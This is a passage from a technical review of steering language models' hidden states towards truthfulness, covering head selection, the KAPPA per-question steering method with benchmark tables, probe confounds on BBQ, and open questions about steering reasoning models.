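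The first four rows also compare base and chat models. With the new selection of heads, the base version improved more than the chat version in both families, by 12.4 points against 8.5 for Llama 2 and by 6.1 against 4.2 for Qwen2.5. The Qwen difference is small compared with the reported variation in the scores, so only the Llama result suggests that chat training makes a model harder to steer towards truth. Du and colleagues instead found a slightly larger average effect in the Instruct model (0.76) than in the base model (0.74) when each used its own direction. Neither result supports a large change in steerability.

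TruthfulQA helps separate truth from assertability because many of its false answers are popular misconceptions, so steering along a vector for common belief should lower the score. However, Zhan and colleagues fitted their vectors to other TruthfulQA questions, where the true answer often denies a myth. The vectors may therefore partly encode scepticism, which would raise the score on this benchmark but could reduce accuracy on questions where the popular belief is right.

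They also had models write free-form answers and asked GPT-5-mini to judge them. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of truthful answers rose from 33.3% to 54.6% with inference-time intervention and to 77.6% with the new selection of heads. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 76.1% to 57.5% with inference-time intervention and rose to 80.6% with the new selection. An evasive answer can count as truthful, so the judge also rated whether each answer was informative. With the new selection, the share of informative answers rose from 5.3% to 27.6% for Llama and from 22.7% to 39.8% for Qwen, so evasion is an unlikely explanation for the gain in truthfulness. However, 5.3% is strangely low for an ordinary chat model, so the absolute figures probably depend a lot on the judge's instructions.

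### Moving the model's choice towards the probe's

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* uses a method called KAPPA to compute a different steering vector for each question, because one fixed vector cannot indicate which of four options is right. Two linear probes on the same hidden state each score every option. The knowledge probe predicts the right option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose.

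Let k be the list of knowledge scores and m the list of prediction scores, and let W be the matrix whose columns are the prediction probe's weight vectors. KAPPA replaces h with

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − m)

Suppose the knowledge scores for options A to D are 2, 0, −1 and −1, and the prediction scores are 0, 3, −1 and −2. The model is about to choose B, but the knowledge probe scores A highest. The formula makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the prediction probe the scores 2, 0, −1 and −1, so that it also scores A highest. The researchers often multiply the knowledge scores by a large factor, such as 30, to strengthen the steering.

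The table gives percent accuracy on four-option TruthfulQA. The fixed vector is the mean difference between hidden states after a right and a wrong option letter. The KAPPA column reports accuracy when steering at six layers.

| Model | No steering | Fixed vector | KAPPA | Knowledge probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
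| Qwen3-4B | 56.5 | 60.1 | 61.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.6 | 73.6 | 77.7 | 85.8 |

KAPPA beat the fixed vector in all four models, and in Llama it closed most of the gap between the output and the probe. On exam questions in science and social science, where the probe was hardly more accurate than the model, steering changed accuracy very little. The method also passes on the probe's mistakes, so it can lower accuracy when the probe is less accurate than the model. On multiple-choice arithmetic, Qwen3-14B was right 63.5% of the time but its knowledge probe only 56.6%, and steering at one layer lowered the model's accuracy to 53.0%.

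The probe may have learned patterns in the dataset's answers rather than the model's own knowledge. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the right answer to about half of the questions is "undetermined", because the text doesn't say. Llama-3.1-8B chose this option in 13% to 27% of cases, while the knowledge probe chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe trained on such questions can learn that "undetermined" is often right, and KAPPA then makes the model choose it more often too. This would raise accuracy without revealing any hidden belief about the people in the question. Probes trained on one dataset also transferred poorly to most others, although those trained on TruthfulQA helped on the BBQ questions about age.

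The researchers ruled out a simpler explanation, that KAPPA just raises the logit of the preferred letter. At the layers where KAPPA works, the directions it uses are 65 to 70 degrees away from those that directly control the letters, and it can transfer from questions with numbered options to questions with lettered ones. But they did not train a decoder on the model's logits, so their results don't show that the hidden states contained an answer that the logits lacked.

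They also tested Qwen2.5-7B without answer options, using probes fitted to multiple-choice questions and steering at one layer. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 41.7% to 44.2%. The fair comparison is with Qwen2.5-7B choosing from options, where steering at one layer raised accuracy from 58.8% to 60.6%, rather than with Llama's much larger gain of 16.8 points. The effect therefore carried over to free-form answers about as well as one could expect. But it was small in both formats, and since TruthfulQA has 817 questions, 2.5 points amounts to 20 answers at most. Steering left free-form accuracy on BBQ almost unchanged and lowered it slightly on arithmetic, from 91.6% to 90.7%.

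### Reasoning models

These experiments provide little evidence about steering a model while it reasons, because the KAPPA tests made the Qwen3 models choose an option immediately, even though they can write a chain of thought. For arithmetic, the format mattered far more than the steering. Qwen2.5-7B was right 47.8% of the time when it had to pick an option at once, and steering at one layer raised this only to 49.6%. When it could write out its answer, it was right 91.6% of the time. The free-form version had no options, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model failed mostly because it hadn't worked through the calculation, not because it couldn't access a finished answer.

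The closest result on reinforcement learning comes from Ravulapalli and Chadha. The Olmo model became worse at their recall task after training with code rewards, and probe-guided steering recovered part of the lost accuracy. They don't report how much.

The recovery shows that at least some of the right answers were still readable from the hidden states and that steering could still get the model to give them. It doesn't show that training had disconnected the output from the hidden states. Steering also more than doubled the accuracy of the fully pretrained Pythia-1.4B, which had no reinforcement learning, so it might have helped the Olmo base model just as much. Finding out whether training caused a new disconnect would require comparing the gain from steering at each checkpoint. The task also tests recall from a prompt, so the result doesn't show whether steering along a truth direction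 would work.

Another of their experiments shows that steering is harder to interpret when a model has to compute its answer. They gave code models real Python programs and asked for the final value of a variable. In one DeepSeek model, steering towards the value a probe had read repaired 49% of errors, but steering towards a wrong value also repaired 33%. Steering towards wrong values repaired some errors in every model tested on these programs, although it had done harm in all 18 runs on the artificial recall task. When steering towards a wrong answer also repairs errors, a successful repair is weak evidence that the model had stored the right answer.

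When a model writes a chain of thought, researchers can steer it before the reasoning, during it or only at the final answer, a choice that did not arise in the other experiments. In the tool-use experiment described earlier, steering early often changed the model's decision, and the model then wrote a justification for the new choice. Steering early along a truth direction might do the same, or the model might notice the error as it reasons and return to its original answer. Steering only at the final answer would avoid both problems, but by then the reasoning has usually named an answer, so the test would mainly measure whether steering can make the model contradict what it has just written.
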